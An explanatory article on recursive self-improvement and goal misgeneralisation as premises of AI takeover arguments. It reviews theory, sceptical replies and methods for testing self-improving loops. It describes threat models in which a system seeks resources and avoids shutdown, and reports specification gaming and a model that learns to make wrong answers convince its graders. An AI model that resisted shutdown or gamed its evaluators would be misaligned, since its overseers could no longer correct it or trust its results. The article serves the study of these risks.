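# Evidence of recursive self-improvement and goal misgeneralisation in existing machine learning systems

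## Two phenomena at the centre of AI takeover arguments

Many arguments about the loss of human control over AI rest on two phenomena in machine learning, recursive self-improvement and goal misgeneralisation. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to produce a better system, which is then better at producing the next one. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns from correct feedback and keeps its skills in new situations, but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. A takeover scenario describes how AI systems could come to hold power that humans cannot take back. In the best-known scenarios, a system becomes powerful through self-improvement and has a wrong goal that sets it against people. Some sceptics answer that nobody has observed either phenomenon.

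### How AI systems get their behaviour

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line. They choose a model, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), and an objective, a formula for scoring the model's output. Training automatically makes small changes to the parameters, over many rounds, to improve the scores.

In reinforcement learning, a model acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a reward, a number meant to be high when the model does what its designers want. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation. Designers set the reward and pick the training situations, but the training procedure finds the policy, and quite different policies may earn the same reward in training. Their differences become apparent only under distribution shift, when the situations the system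 meets later differ from those in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes two ways a policy may fail under distribution shift: it may become incompetent, or it may stay competent but advance the wrong goal.

A language model learns to predict text, and developers then usually refine it with reinforcement learning, often using rewards based on human ratings. On its own, the model only turns an input into an output. A language-model agent is the model plus a harness, the program around it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) explains that the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it stores information and when it stops. The harness also runs the model through repeated rounds of reasoning, acting and observing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this means no person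 has to guide each step. Rewriting the harness can therefore improve an agent without any change to the model.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A system that scores higher on one benchmark may not be better in general, especially if its developers used the same tasks to decide which changes to keep.

### Self-improvement as the source of speed and power

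A machine shop can use its lathe to cut the parts for a more accurate lathe, then use that lathe to cut the parts for an even more accurate one. Each round improves the shop's ability to make further improvements. Making better door handles would improve the shop's product but not its lathe.

The application of this idea to AI goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

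Most quotations leave out the end of Good's sentence. As the filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, it adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The problem of control was therefore part of the idea from the start. Good's paper opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

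Good's reasoning is weakest where it moves from a machine that designs a better successor to an intelligence explosion. There is no explosion if each round of improvement brings a smaller gain than the last. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes this precise with a quantity from nuclear physics, *k*, which is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron brings about in a pile of uranium. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at *k* = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. For AI, the counterpart of *k* is the return on reinvested thinking, which is how much further improvement a system can make with the improvement it has just gained.

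In one case Yudkowsky considered, an amount of work *w* buys only log(*w*) of improvement. Reinvesting that gain yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is barely more, so the gains soon level off, an outcome he called a fizzle. With *k* a little above 1, AI would speed up growth gradually enough to give people some chance to react. With *k* far above 1, a system could reach great power before anyone had time to respond. Yudkowsky defended this last possibility, but he offered the uranium pile as a simple starting illustration and said explicitly that it was not evidence about AI.

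Self-improvement contributes speed and power to the takeover argument. People can usually correct a faulty system or switch it off if they have years to study it, but they may not manage to in days. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives a version of the argument in which superhuman systems might gain decisive abilities, for instance in technology design or strategy, through an intelligence explosion, or might already have them without one.

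Recursive self-improvement was a subject for futurists for about half a century. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes how quickly it then became a business aim, with one company named Recursive. He judges the direct evidence for it to be thinner than the evidence that AI threatens cybersecurity. He also found that people mean different things by the term. At an event in October 2026, he joined a working group on the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement, and its members soon realised they had to be clearer about whether a process counts if humans still perform some of the steps.

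### A wrong goal as the source of conflict

A new office assistant might learn the job from a manager's approval. The manager approves whenever the urgent letters are on top of the pile, and for months every urgent letter happens to arrive in a yellow envelope. The feedback is correct each time. When the senders change their stationery, the assistant still puts yellow envelopes on top, as quickly and neatly as before. The assistant has learned a proxy goal, which matched the intended goal during training but can differ from it in other situations.

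*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the worry about AI systems its modern form. It distinguishes the purpose for which training selects a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in the bottle, but it has no goal. A trained neural network might have one, if it searches internally through possible plans and picks those that score well by some standard. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* being Greek for "below") and its standard the mesa-objective. Programmers write the training objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to produce good results in training.

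Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It receives a reward of 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. A rule that gives a reward of 1 for reaching anything red would produce exactly the same rewards in these mazes, so the rewards can't be used to distinguish the two rules. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent that scored perfectly in the original mazes may still go to the doors, or it may consistently and expertly navigate to the red objects instead.

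Why would training produce an internal searcher at all? Hubinger and colleagues answered with what they called a toy model. Let *P* be the total effort that training can spend, and suppose the world contains *N* kinds of situation, each needing different behaviour. Effort that goes into ready-made habits has to be divided among all *N*. If the model can instead do an amount *x* of searching whenever it meets a situation, that effort applies in full every time, although building such a searcher costs training an amount *f*(*x*). Each situation then receives

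(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

As *N* grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, so training on very varied tasks should favour models that search. This mathematical model rests on strong simplifications, as its inventors acknowledged, and it addresses only whether a system will have a goal of its own, not whether that goal will be wrong.

The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues was deliberately theoretical. They wrote that the machine learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that they expected them mainly in more advanced systems. They also described the goal as something inside the network, where it is hard to check. Ngo and colleagues, like most later writers, instead define goal misgeneralisation by what a system competently does in new situations.

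In the takeover argument, an AI comes into conflict with humans because it has a wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues argue that a highly capable system with broad goals of its own would probably try to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, because both help with almost any goal. If such a system lacked great power, people would fix it. A very powerful system need not be a threat if its goals aren't wrong. Yudkowsky remarked that an intelligence explosion could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals.

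### The sceptical argument

If the case for concern rests on these two phenomena, an obvious reply is to ask where they are. Set out in steps, the reply runs as follows:

1. Takeover scenarios need recursive self-improvement, goal misgeneralisation, or both.
2. Nobody has observed either phenomenon.
3. If they were real dangers, somebody would have observed them by now.
4. Takeover scenarios are therefore implausible.

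El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, comes close to making this argument. He writes that two widely read warnings of 2025 rely on the same chain of events, from an intelligence explosion through superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and reports "exactly zero instances" of the explosion in the sixty years since Good. By his account, experiments in self-improvement levelled off after one or two cycles, and human researchers devised every major new architecture from 2023 to 2025. He concludes that the continued absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism", meaning that an explosion should now be considered less likely. He concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration.

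The investor Marc Andreessen is sceptical for a different reason. He holds that claims about AI destroying humanity are unfalsifiable, and so not science. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning premise by premise. His objection is hard to reconcile with the objection that the expected observations have not turned up, because if no observation could count against a claim, their absence cannot make it less credible.

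To its credit, the numbered argument treats the danger as testable, and it also matters for policy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Someone who accepts the sceptical argument has a reason to wait.

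Premise 2 comes first because it is a question about existing evidence. The answer depends on how strong a form of each phenomenon is required. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 statement from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as a system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reported in July that no AI could create a complete, improved copy of itself, but that AI could already optimise small parts of its own software. Good's idea was also broader than a program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats it as a feedback process that can run through people, AI agents and computing infrastructure together.

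*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several authors who object that critics often misread the case for catastrophe as one chain of events when it consists of many separate paths. If correct, this objection would weaken premise 1. The sceptical argument relies on premise 3 alone to get from "not seen" to "not real", and premise 3 holds only if systems built so far would have shown the danger. If premise 2 is false, the sceptical argument fails as it stands, but that does not make takeover likely, since an agent that runs to the wrong object in a maze is far from causing a catastrophe.

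### An early stock-taking

In October 2023 Rose Hadshar, a researcher at AI Impacts, published *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. The review is now dated, but it gives a baseline for premise 2. To assess the danger that AI systems with wrong goals would seek power, Hadshar reviewed the literature, interviewed six AI researchers and compiled a database of empirical cases. Most of the interviewees called the evidence for misaligned power-seeking at least somewhat speculative or uncertain, even though all six worked on existential risk and none was a sceptic.

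Hadshar found strong evidence for specification gaming, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward. One collection contained more than 70 examples. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that earned points for hitting targets drove in circles, crashing repeatedly, and never finished the race. Some cases outside the laboratory were harmful. A healthcare screening system used predicted costs as a stand-in for illness and rated Black patients as less sick than they were because less money was spent on their care. In both cases the designers had rewarded or measured the wrong thing. Goal misgeneralisation is a harder problem because it occurs despite correct feedback.

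Hadshar found little evidence of goal misgeneralisation. Every example came from a demonstration, some with very crude differences between training and test, and none had caused harm in the real world. The demonstrations showed how systems behaved but could not establish that a system had learned a goal at all. Hadshar added that in practice a wrong goal often looks like incompetence. An image classifier that has learned to call a tumour malignant when there is a ruler in the picture will misdiagnose patients, and developers are unlikely to deploy it. She also found strong conceptual arguments and some formal proofs about power-seeking, but no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world.

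Hadshar thus reported much the same absence that El Louadi would report two years later, but drew a different conclusion from it. Goal misgeneralisation might never affect AI systems to a harmful degree, it might appear only in systems that pursued goals more consistently than those of 2023, or researchers might need better tools for looking inside networks to identify it. The evidence did not show which explanation was correct, and she judged it hard to be very confident either that misaligned power-seeking posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. Her database included entries on self-improvement, but she did not assess the evidence for it in the review.

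## What makes self-improvement recursive

Whether anyone has observed recursive self-improvement depends on what "recursive" means. A self-improvement loop uses an AI system's own outputs or experience to change that system or its successor, and keeps the changes. The loop is recursive if its gains include a greater ability to make further gains. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, described such a system as one that "gets better at getting better". According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky likewise distinguished a system's capacity to improve from its performance on tasks in the 2000s.

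Yampolskiy distinguished recursive self-improvement from weaker kinds of change. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection, but the new code does the same job as the old. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate solutions, can make a program perform better without changing its basic method. A system that adds resources such as memory may run faster, but to improve recursively it would have to invent a faster kind of memory.

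The part of a loop that proposes changes is the improver. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use the term a little more broadly, to include the steps that evaluate and select changes. In slightly simplified notation, they write one round of improvement as

*X*ₙ₊₁ = *I*ₙ(*X*ₙ, *F*ₙ),

where *X*ₙ is the thing that changes in round *n*, *F*ₙ is the feedback and *I*ₙ is the improver. Often *X* is a model or its harness, and *I* stays the same from round to round. A pupil whose teacher sets the same kind of drill every week may get steadily better at arithmetic, but the teaching does not get better. Recursion becomes possible once the improver is among the things that change.

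### What improves, and who checks the change

Researchers use "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" for very different ambitions. To distinguish these, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves and who validates the change. It identifies four main targets of improvement.

| What improves | Example | Papers |
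|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | An agent adds a new tool to its own harness | 393 |
| Trained weights (the model's parameters) | A model trains on its own correct solutions | 340 |
| The evaluator | A model becomes a better judge of answers | 318 |
| The research process | An agent proposes and runs AI experiments | 139 |

The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. Some of the work on behaviour in use does not describe a loop, because no improvement carries over from one task to the next. For example, a model that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake starts the next task unchanged. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this local improvement and reserves "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates.

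Loops also differ in how far they run without people. A person may review each change, as a programmer does when accepting or rejecting code that an AI suggests. An automatic signal, such as a set of software tests, may instead guide the loop while people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Chen, Wang and Qu placed nearly all the papers in the second category. They considered a closed loop that improves its own evaluator the most consequential combination, because such a system rewrites its own definition of "better", but few papers attempt this.

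The counts are approximate because the survey relied on keyword rules and a single annotator, and it could include AI companies' internal work only if they had published it. Answering its two questions also does not establish whether a loop is recursive, because a closed loop can run for a year without changing the system that makes the improvements.

### Five claims about a loop

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates five claims that are easy to confuse. The example below, which uses invented numbers, is an agent that repairs software faults and rewrites part of its own harness after each round of work.

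1. Product gain means that the final system does better than the initial one on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes. The original agent repairs 40 out of 100 new faults, and the final agent repairs 60.
2. Accumulation means that performance rises over the rounds. The agent repairs 40 faults, then 45, 51, 56 and 60, instead of staying at 40 until one lucky change takes it to 60.
3. Repeatability means that the loop produces gains again when researchers rerun it from the start. Three fresh runs end at 57, 61 and 58.
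4. Improver gain means that a later improver beats an earlier one at producing successors when both begin with the same system and have equal budgets. Researchers give a copy of the original agent and a day of computing to the improver from round 1, and the same to the improver from round 10. The older improver turns its copy into an agent that repairs 45 faults, and the newer one gets its copy to 52.
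5. Compounding means that improver gains themselves grow. The improver from round 20 gets its copy to 63, so it beats the round-10 improver by 11 faults, where the round-10 improver had beaten the original by only 7.

An improver that never changes can produce product gain, accumulation and repeatability, just as the teacher with the weekly drills can produce a better pupil, week after week and in class after class. Many useful systems work this way. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that the part that makes the improvements is "almost always a fixed program", so that "the loop improves the system but nothing improves the loop". Improver gain is the first claim on the list that is distinctively recursive. It does not depend on the others, because a run might produce a better improver even if its own scores never rose steadily.

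Some agents can edit their own improver, but an edit may have no effect or make the improver worse. Rising scores during the run do not prove that the improver got better, because the agent changes along with it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two states of a system, A and B, which have the same score. Any improver would gain 0.1 from state A and 0.8 from state B. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally good. Even an excellent improver can look weak if the agent is already close to a perfect score, because there is little left to gain. To separate the improver's effect from the agent's, researchers have to apply both improvers to the same starting system, in an experiment called a swap test.

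### How gains feed back

Even a real improver gain may lead to very little or to a great deal, depending on how strongly each gain speeds up the next. A simple growth model shows the possibilities. Let *A* be a system's ability to produce improvements, and suppose that

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^*r*.

The left-hand side is the rate at which *A* grows. The positive constant *c* sets the overall pace, and *r* measures how strongly current ability speeds up further gains. If *r* is 0, ability has no effect on the pace, and *A* grows by the same amount every month.

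The important threshold is *r* = 1. Each doubling of *A* requires a gain twice as large as the doubling before it, but by then the system is working 2^*r* times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

*k* = 2 / 2^*r* = 2^(1 − *r*)

times as long as the one before. (This *k* is unrelated to the *k* of Yudkowsky's uranium pile, and here a smaller value means faster growth.) If *r* is below 1, *k* is above 1 and the doublings take longer and longer, although *A* never stops growing. At *r* = 1 every doubling takes equally long, which is exponential growth. If *r* is above 1, the doublings speed up.

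Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The table gives the times in months.

| *k* | *r* | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.51 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 39 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| 1.3 | 0.62 | 34 | 127 | 511 |

After ten doublings, *A* is about a thousand times its initial value. This takes a little over three years with *k* = 0.7 and more than 42 years with *k* = 1.3, although the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases. With *k* = 0.7, infinitely many doublings take only 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months, at which point *A* becomes infinite in the model.

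Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) describes a more extreme case, in which computer engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design. If chip speed first doubled in 18 months, the engineers would then think twice as fast and need only nine months for the next doubling. Each doubling would take half as long as the one before (*k* = 0.5), so all the doublings would fall within 36 months. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and offered it only to show how strong feedback affects a growth curve.

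No real quantity grows to infinity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that friction usually slows such growth long before that point and bends the curve into an S. For example, the human population doubled in about 1,100 years, then 660, 140, 60 and 40, reaching 6.4 billion in 2000, according to Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, but its growth has slowed since then.

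Recursion also does not require an explosion. In the model, greater ability brings faster gains whenever *r* is above 0, so gains can compound even while each doubling takes longer than the last. The economist Robin Hanson similarly objected, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, that factors can encourage one another's growth in a loop without growth accelerating.

Nobody has a reliable value of *r* for AI research. Researchers usually try to estimate a related quantity, the returns to research, which is 1 if doubling research input doubles the efficiency of AI software and 2 if it quadruples that efficiency. If AI does the research, and its labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, the threshold for accelerating growth is again 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, because the estimates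 so far rest on flawed data and models.

The equation also leaves out a good deal:

- Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out, so *c* and *r* need not stay constant. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds rising difficulty to its own model, along with the delay before a gain in capability speeds up research and the share of the gain lost on the way.
- Researchers need more than thought. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models better AI software as more research labour but holds computing power for experiments constant. As Genewein and colleagues observe, even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for large experiments to finish and for factories to make better chips.
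- A loop needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers, since nobody yet knows how to scale up evaluation as fast as the systems it has to judge.
- A single number cannot represent an uneven set of skills. A system might become much better at writing code without becoming better at choosing which experiments to run.

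Accelerating progress would not prove that AI had become better at improving AI. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even as each improvement takes more work, if enough contributors work in parallel and share their results.

### Four hard cases

Gradient descent is the usual rule for calculating the small parameter changes that train a neural network. Training can improve the model enormously while leaving the rule unchanged. Yampolskiy, borrowing a term from Yudkowsky, uses "non-recursive optimisation" for an arrangement in which one component optimises another. The process would be recursive if the trained model designed a better training rule, and that rule then trained a successor that designed an even better one.

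A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, and an optimising compiler also makes the result run faster. Because a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own code. Yampolskiy suggests that such a program might speed itself up by 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and soon not at all. The faster compiler still applies the same optimisations, so it produces much the same code in less time. Yudkowsky compares this to buying a single bond and spending the interest. The bond raises the owner's income once, but the income grows exponentially only if the owner keeps reinvesting the interest.

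Game programs that play against themselves are harder to classify. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, a neural network guides a search through possible moves. The search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network then trains on the results, which makes the next search better. If only the training rule counts as the improver, the process is not recursive, because the rule never changes. But the network also helps to produce its own training data, and a stronger network produces better data. Genewein and colleagues therefore count AlphaZero as a case of recursive improvement through data, with the system's design held fixed. Treating the network as part of the improver seems reasonable, but the recursion is narrow, because AlphaZero gets better at producing training data for its games and no better at designing AI.

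In the last case, a company's staff use its own AI model to build the next one. Yudkowsky discussed a forerunner in 2008, when people argued that chip design was already recursive because chip engineers used computers. He proposed testing this by asking how much the rate of progress would change if the tools changed. If Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, he guessed, a doubling might take them 19 months instead of 18, which would be very weak feedback. A commenter replied that nobody could design modern chips on such old machines, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many of them together. The same test applies to an AI company whose staff had to work with last year's model. If the next model arrived a year late rather than a week late, the company's products would have become an important part of its improver, even with people in charge. Yampolskiy classed human-AI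 teams as "indirect" recursive improvement, though he hesitated to call it self-improvement while the scientists themselves stayed the same.

### Where authors draw the line

Much of the disagreement over the term is about how much people are involved. Under Anthropic's definition, they play no part in designing the successor. Describing the path to that point, Anthropic says today's agents can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and gives the date for "closing the loop" as "20XX?". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a separate term, autonomous recursive self-improvement, for successive improvements in which AI does much of the work with limited human direction. It also notes that more AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained recursive process.

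Genewein and colleagues apply a looser standard, arguing that weak recursive loops already operate wherever AI helps to write research code, design chips or search for better network designs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, used the term in this looser sense in November 2026 when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes an approach in which AI systems help scientists to design, train and debug their successors. His claim therefore does not contradict Anthropic's statement that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

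Definitions also differ on how much the improver has to change. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires only that a retained change alter how the system produces its next improvement, even if the edited improver is no better than the old one. *From Grind to Grasp* is stricter, requiring that a successor be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and that such gains continue along a sequence of systems. Yampolskiy went further, expecting a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns and make ever larger improvements. In 2015 he knew of no working example.

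Autonomy and improver gain can occur separately. A system might build its successor without help, but the successor might be no better at building the next one. A team of people and AI systems might become faster at improving AI with every generation while people still made the important decisions. El Louadi reports "zero instances" of an intelligence explosion, by which he means runaway growth, but some improvers could still have become better at making improvements.

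Many researchers who use the label do not claim to have produced a better improver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers up to October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 90 experimental studies that described their own systems in those terms, and only 26 of them made that claim.

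## How to test whether a system has become better at improving itself

Twenty-six of the studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving claim to have produced a better improver. A score that rises from round to round is weak evidence for such a claim, because of three results that Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove. Chance alone can push the score up. The grader of a held-out test may make the same mistakes as the verifier inside the loop. Even a real gain may be due to the system that the improver worked on, not to the improver.

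### Gains from noise

An agent that attempts the same tasks twice will usually get two slightly different scores, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes to an agent, none of which makes it any better or worse. The loop scores every version on the same tasks and keeps a change whenever the new score is the highest so far. The first change has one chance in two of beating the original agent's score. The next has to be the highest of three scores, which has a probability of 1/3, and the last has to be the highest of 100. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

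1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The recorded score rises each time the loop accepts a change. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 × 2 ≈ 5 points above the agent's true performance. The recorded gain therefore averages about 5 points, even though the agent has not improved.

The more candidates a loop scores, the larger the illusion becomes. With the same 2 points of noise, the formula gives these averages:

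| Useless changes tried | Changes accepted | Reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A held-out test of the final agent would show no gain on average, as long as the test's errors did not favour the selected version.

The calculation assumes that every version's score has the same amount of noise and that the errors are independent. In real loops, all versions face the same tasks, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept no useless changes. Some loops also require a new version to win by a margin. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore offer 4.2 as a reference point, not a minimum for real loops.

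*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop called AIDE² that proposed 99 rewrites of an agent's code and accepted seven. Two more runs accepted two and four. In the noise model, the number of acceptances has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so none of these counts would be surprising if every rewrite had been useless. Averaging each score over several attempts, as AIDE² did, reduces the false gain due to noise but doesn't change the expected number of acceptances. The agent's performance on four benchmarks that were not used to select the rewrites is better evidence that it improved.

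Reusing a benchmark also lets an improver with access to earlier results fit its later proposals to the quirks of those tasks, as Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. Standard statistical corrections account for choosing the best of several candidates and for testing many times, but not for candidates that already depend on the test data.

Sun and colleagues measured the effect in a loop where a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds. They used 50,000 examples held out from the loop to check which accepted changes were real improvements. With acceptance rules from existing systems and other statistical methods, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not real improvements. Their own rule, REUSE, accepted no false improvements, and its final performance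 came within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

REUSE gives the improver only the decision to accept or reject, never the score. Later proposals can then depend on the benchmark only through the sequence of past decisions, and the number of possible sequences is finite. If each round has *K* candidates, *p* acceptances before round *t* can have come about in

C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^*p*

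ways, where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose *p* rounds out of *t* − 1. REUSE divides its total allowance for error among all of them, so it demands stronger evidence as the run goes on and will miss small improvements late in a long run.

Even under the worst of the rival rules, about four out of five accepted changes were genuine improvements, though this was a single, fairly simple task. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also cite studies of image-recognition benchmarks and machine learning competitions, which found that reusing test sets caused less overfitting than the theoretical worst case. Noise is a good reason to require a held-out test, but it does not show that most rising scores are due to chance.

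### Graders that share a bias

Testing on new tasks removes the advantage an agent gets from having been selected on the old ones, but someone or something still has to grade the answers. If the verifier inside the loop is a language model that overrates long, confident answers, the loop will select agents that write them, and a held-out test graded by the same model will overrate those agents too.

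Chen, Zhu and Zheng express this with a number λ, which measures how much of the verifier's bias the held-out grader shares. It is 0 if the grader's errors have nothing to do with that bias and 1 if the grader is the same model used in the same way. On average,

measured gain = true gain + λ × (increase in the verifier's bias over the run).

If the verifier overrates the original agent by 2 points and the final agent by 12, a grader that shares half of this bias will overrate them by 1 and 6 points. It will therefore overstate the gain by 5 points, however many new tasks the test contains.

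*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. A small language model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on those judgements. The share of its answers that it passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, but its accuracy was about 0.20 both before and after training, because it had learned to make wrong answers look right. Judges from other companies' model families accepted many of the same errors, and a panel of three that passed an answer only if all three agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. A grader from a different family therefore does not guarantee a λ of zero.

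Zhou obtained this gap by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers, and it fell to around 0.1 when the model could reason step by step. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the model's reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem, and it often can't in the cases where people would most like to use a model as a judge.

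Verifiers that are not language models can also have exploitable flaws. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics loop that accepted new skills only after several rounds of checks, but never completed its target task in 123 rounds. One check counted a reach as successful if the arm came within a certain distance of the object, and the agent learned to stop at exactly that distance.

### Separating the improver from the system

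A held-out test with a sound grader can confirm that the gains are real and growing, but not whether the improver or the system it works on is responsible. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's example of two states with equal scores, A and B, an early improver gains 0.1 from A and a later one gains 0.8 from B. The run fills in only two of the four entries in this table:

| Starting system | Gain with the early improver | Gain with the later improver |
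|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | not observed |
| B | not observed | 0.8 |

The run is consistent with the two improvers being equally good, and also with the later one being far better. They are equally good if the later improver would also have gained 0.1 from A and the early one would have gained 0.8 from B. The later one is far better if it would have gained 0.8 from A and the early one would have gained only 0.1 from B.

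The formal result assumes that each state of the system always comes with the same improver. Under that assumption, more runs of the same kind do not help, because they fill in the same entries again. In practice, two runs may reach the same state with different improvers, which would provide some information. But agents that edit their improver only through the changes they retain come close to meeting the assumption.

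### The swap test

The way out is to fill in the missing entries, which researchers can do with a swap test in five steps:

1. They save the improver at an early and at a later stage of its development.
2. They choose a starting system and make an identical copy for each improver.
3. They give both improvers the same budget, with the same tools and the same underlying language model.
4. Each improver produces a successor from its copy. The researchers repeat this several times, because one attempt may be lucky.
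5. They test all the successors on held-out tasks, with a grader independent of the verifier, and report the difference between the two groups along with its uncertainty.

In MetaRSI's version of the test, for instance, the later improver added 7.2 points to a system and the original added 4.9.

Each step can go wrong. Two starting systems can have equal scores and still differ, as A and B do. Chen, Zhu and Zheng rejected a comparison by a system called SwarmRSI because the later improver carried over pieces of solutions from earlier tasks. Budgets can also differ when two improvers make the same number of proposals, since one may use far more computing power for each.

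Saving an old improver is easy when its knowledge consists of instructions, code or stored notes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) explains that researchers can then restore the earlier version without changing anything else. If the knowledge is in a model's weights, they can compare the model with a checkpoint, an earlier saved copy of those weights. But in a further test, in which the improver revises itself, restoring old weights also changes the system being revised, so the test needs a different design.

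*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes tests that give both improvers the same experience from tests that let each collect its own within equal limits. The first kind isolates how well an improver uses data, while the second also tests how well it gathers data. The survey adds that the later improver should produce a positive gain, not just a larger gain than the other improver, because one that only does less damage is not yet useful. It also recommends trying several starting systems where possible, since an improver may be better for one and worse for another.

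A successful swap test does not show whether the better improver was worth developing. The test's equal budgets exclude the resources used to develop the later improver, and these may exceed everything it saves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends accounting for total resource use separately.

Noise is the greatest practical obstacle, because each data point in a swap test requires a whole run of the loop. Srikanth and colleagues compared an agent that AIDE² had discovered with the human-engineered agent that had driven the original run. Each agent worked on improving the same starting system, in three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. They called the result inconclusive and said a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

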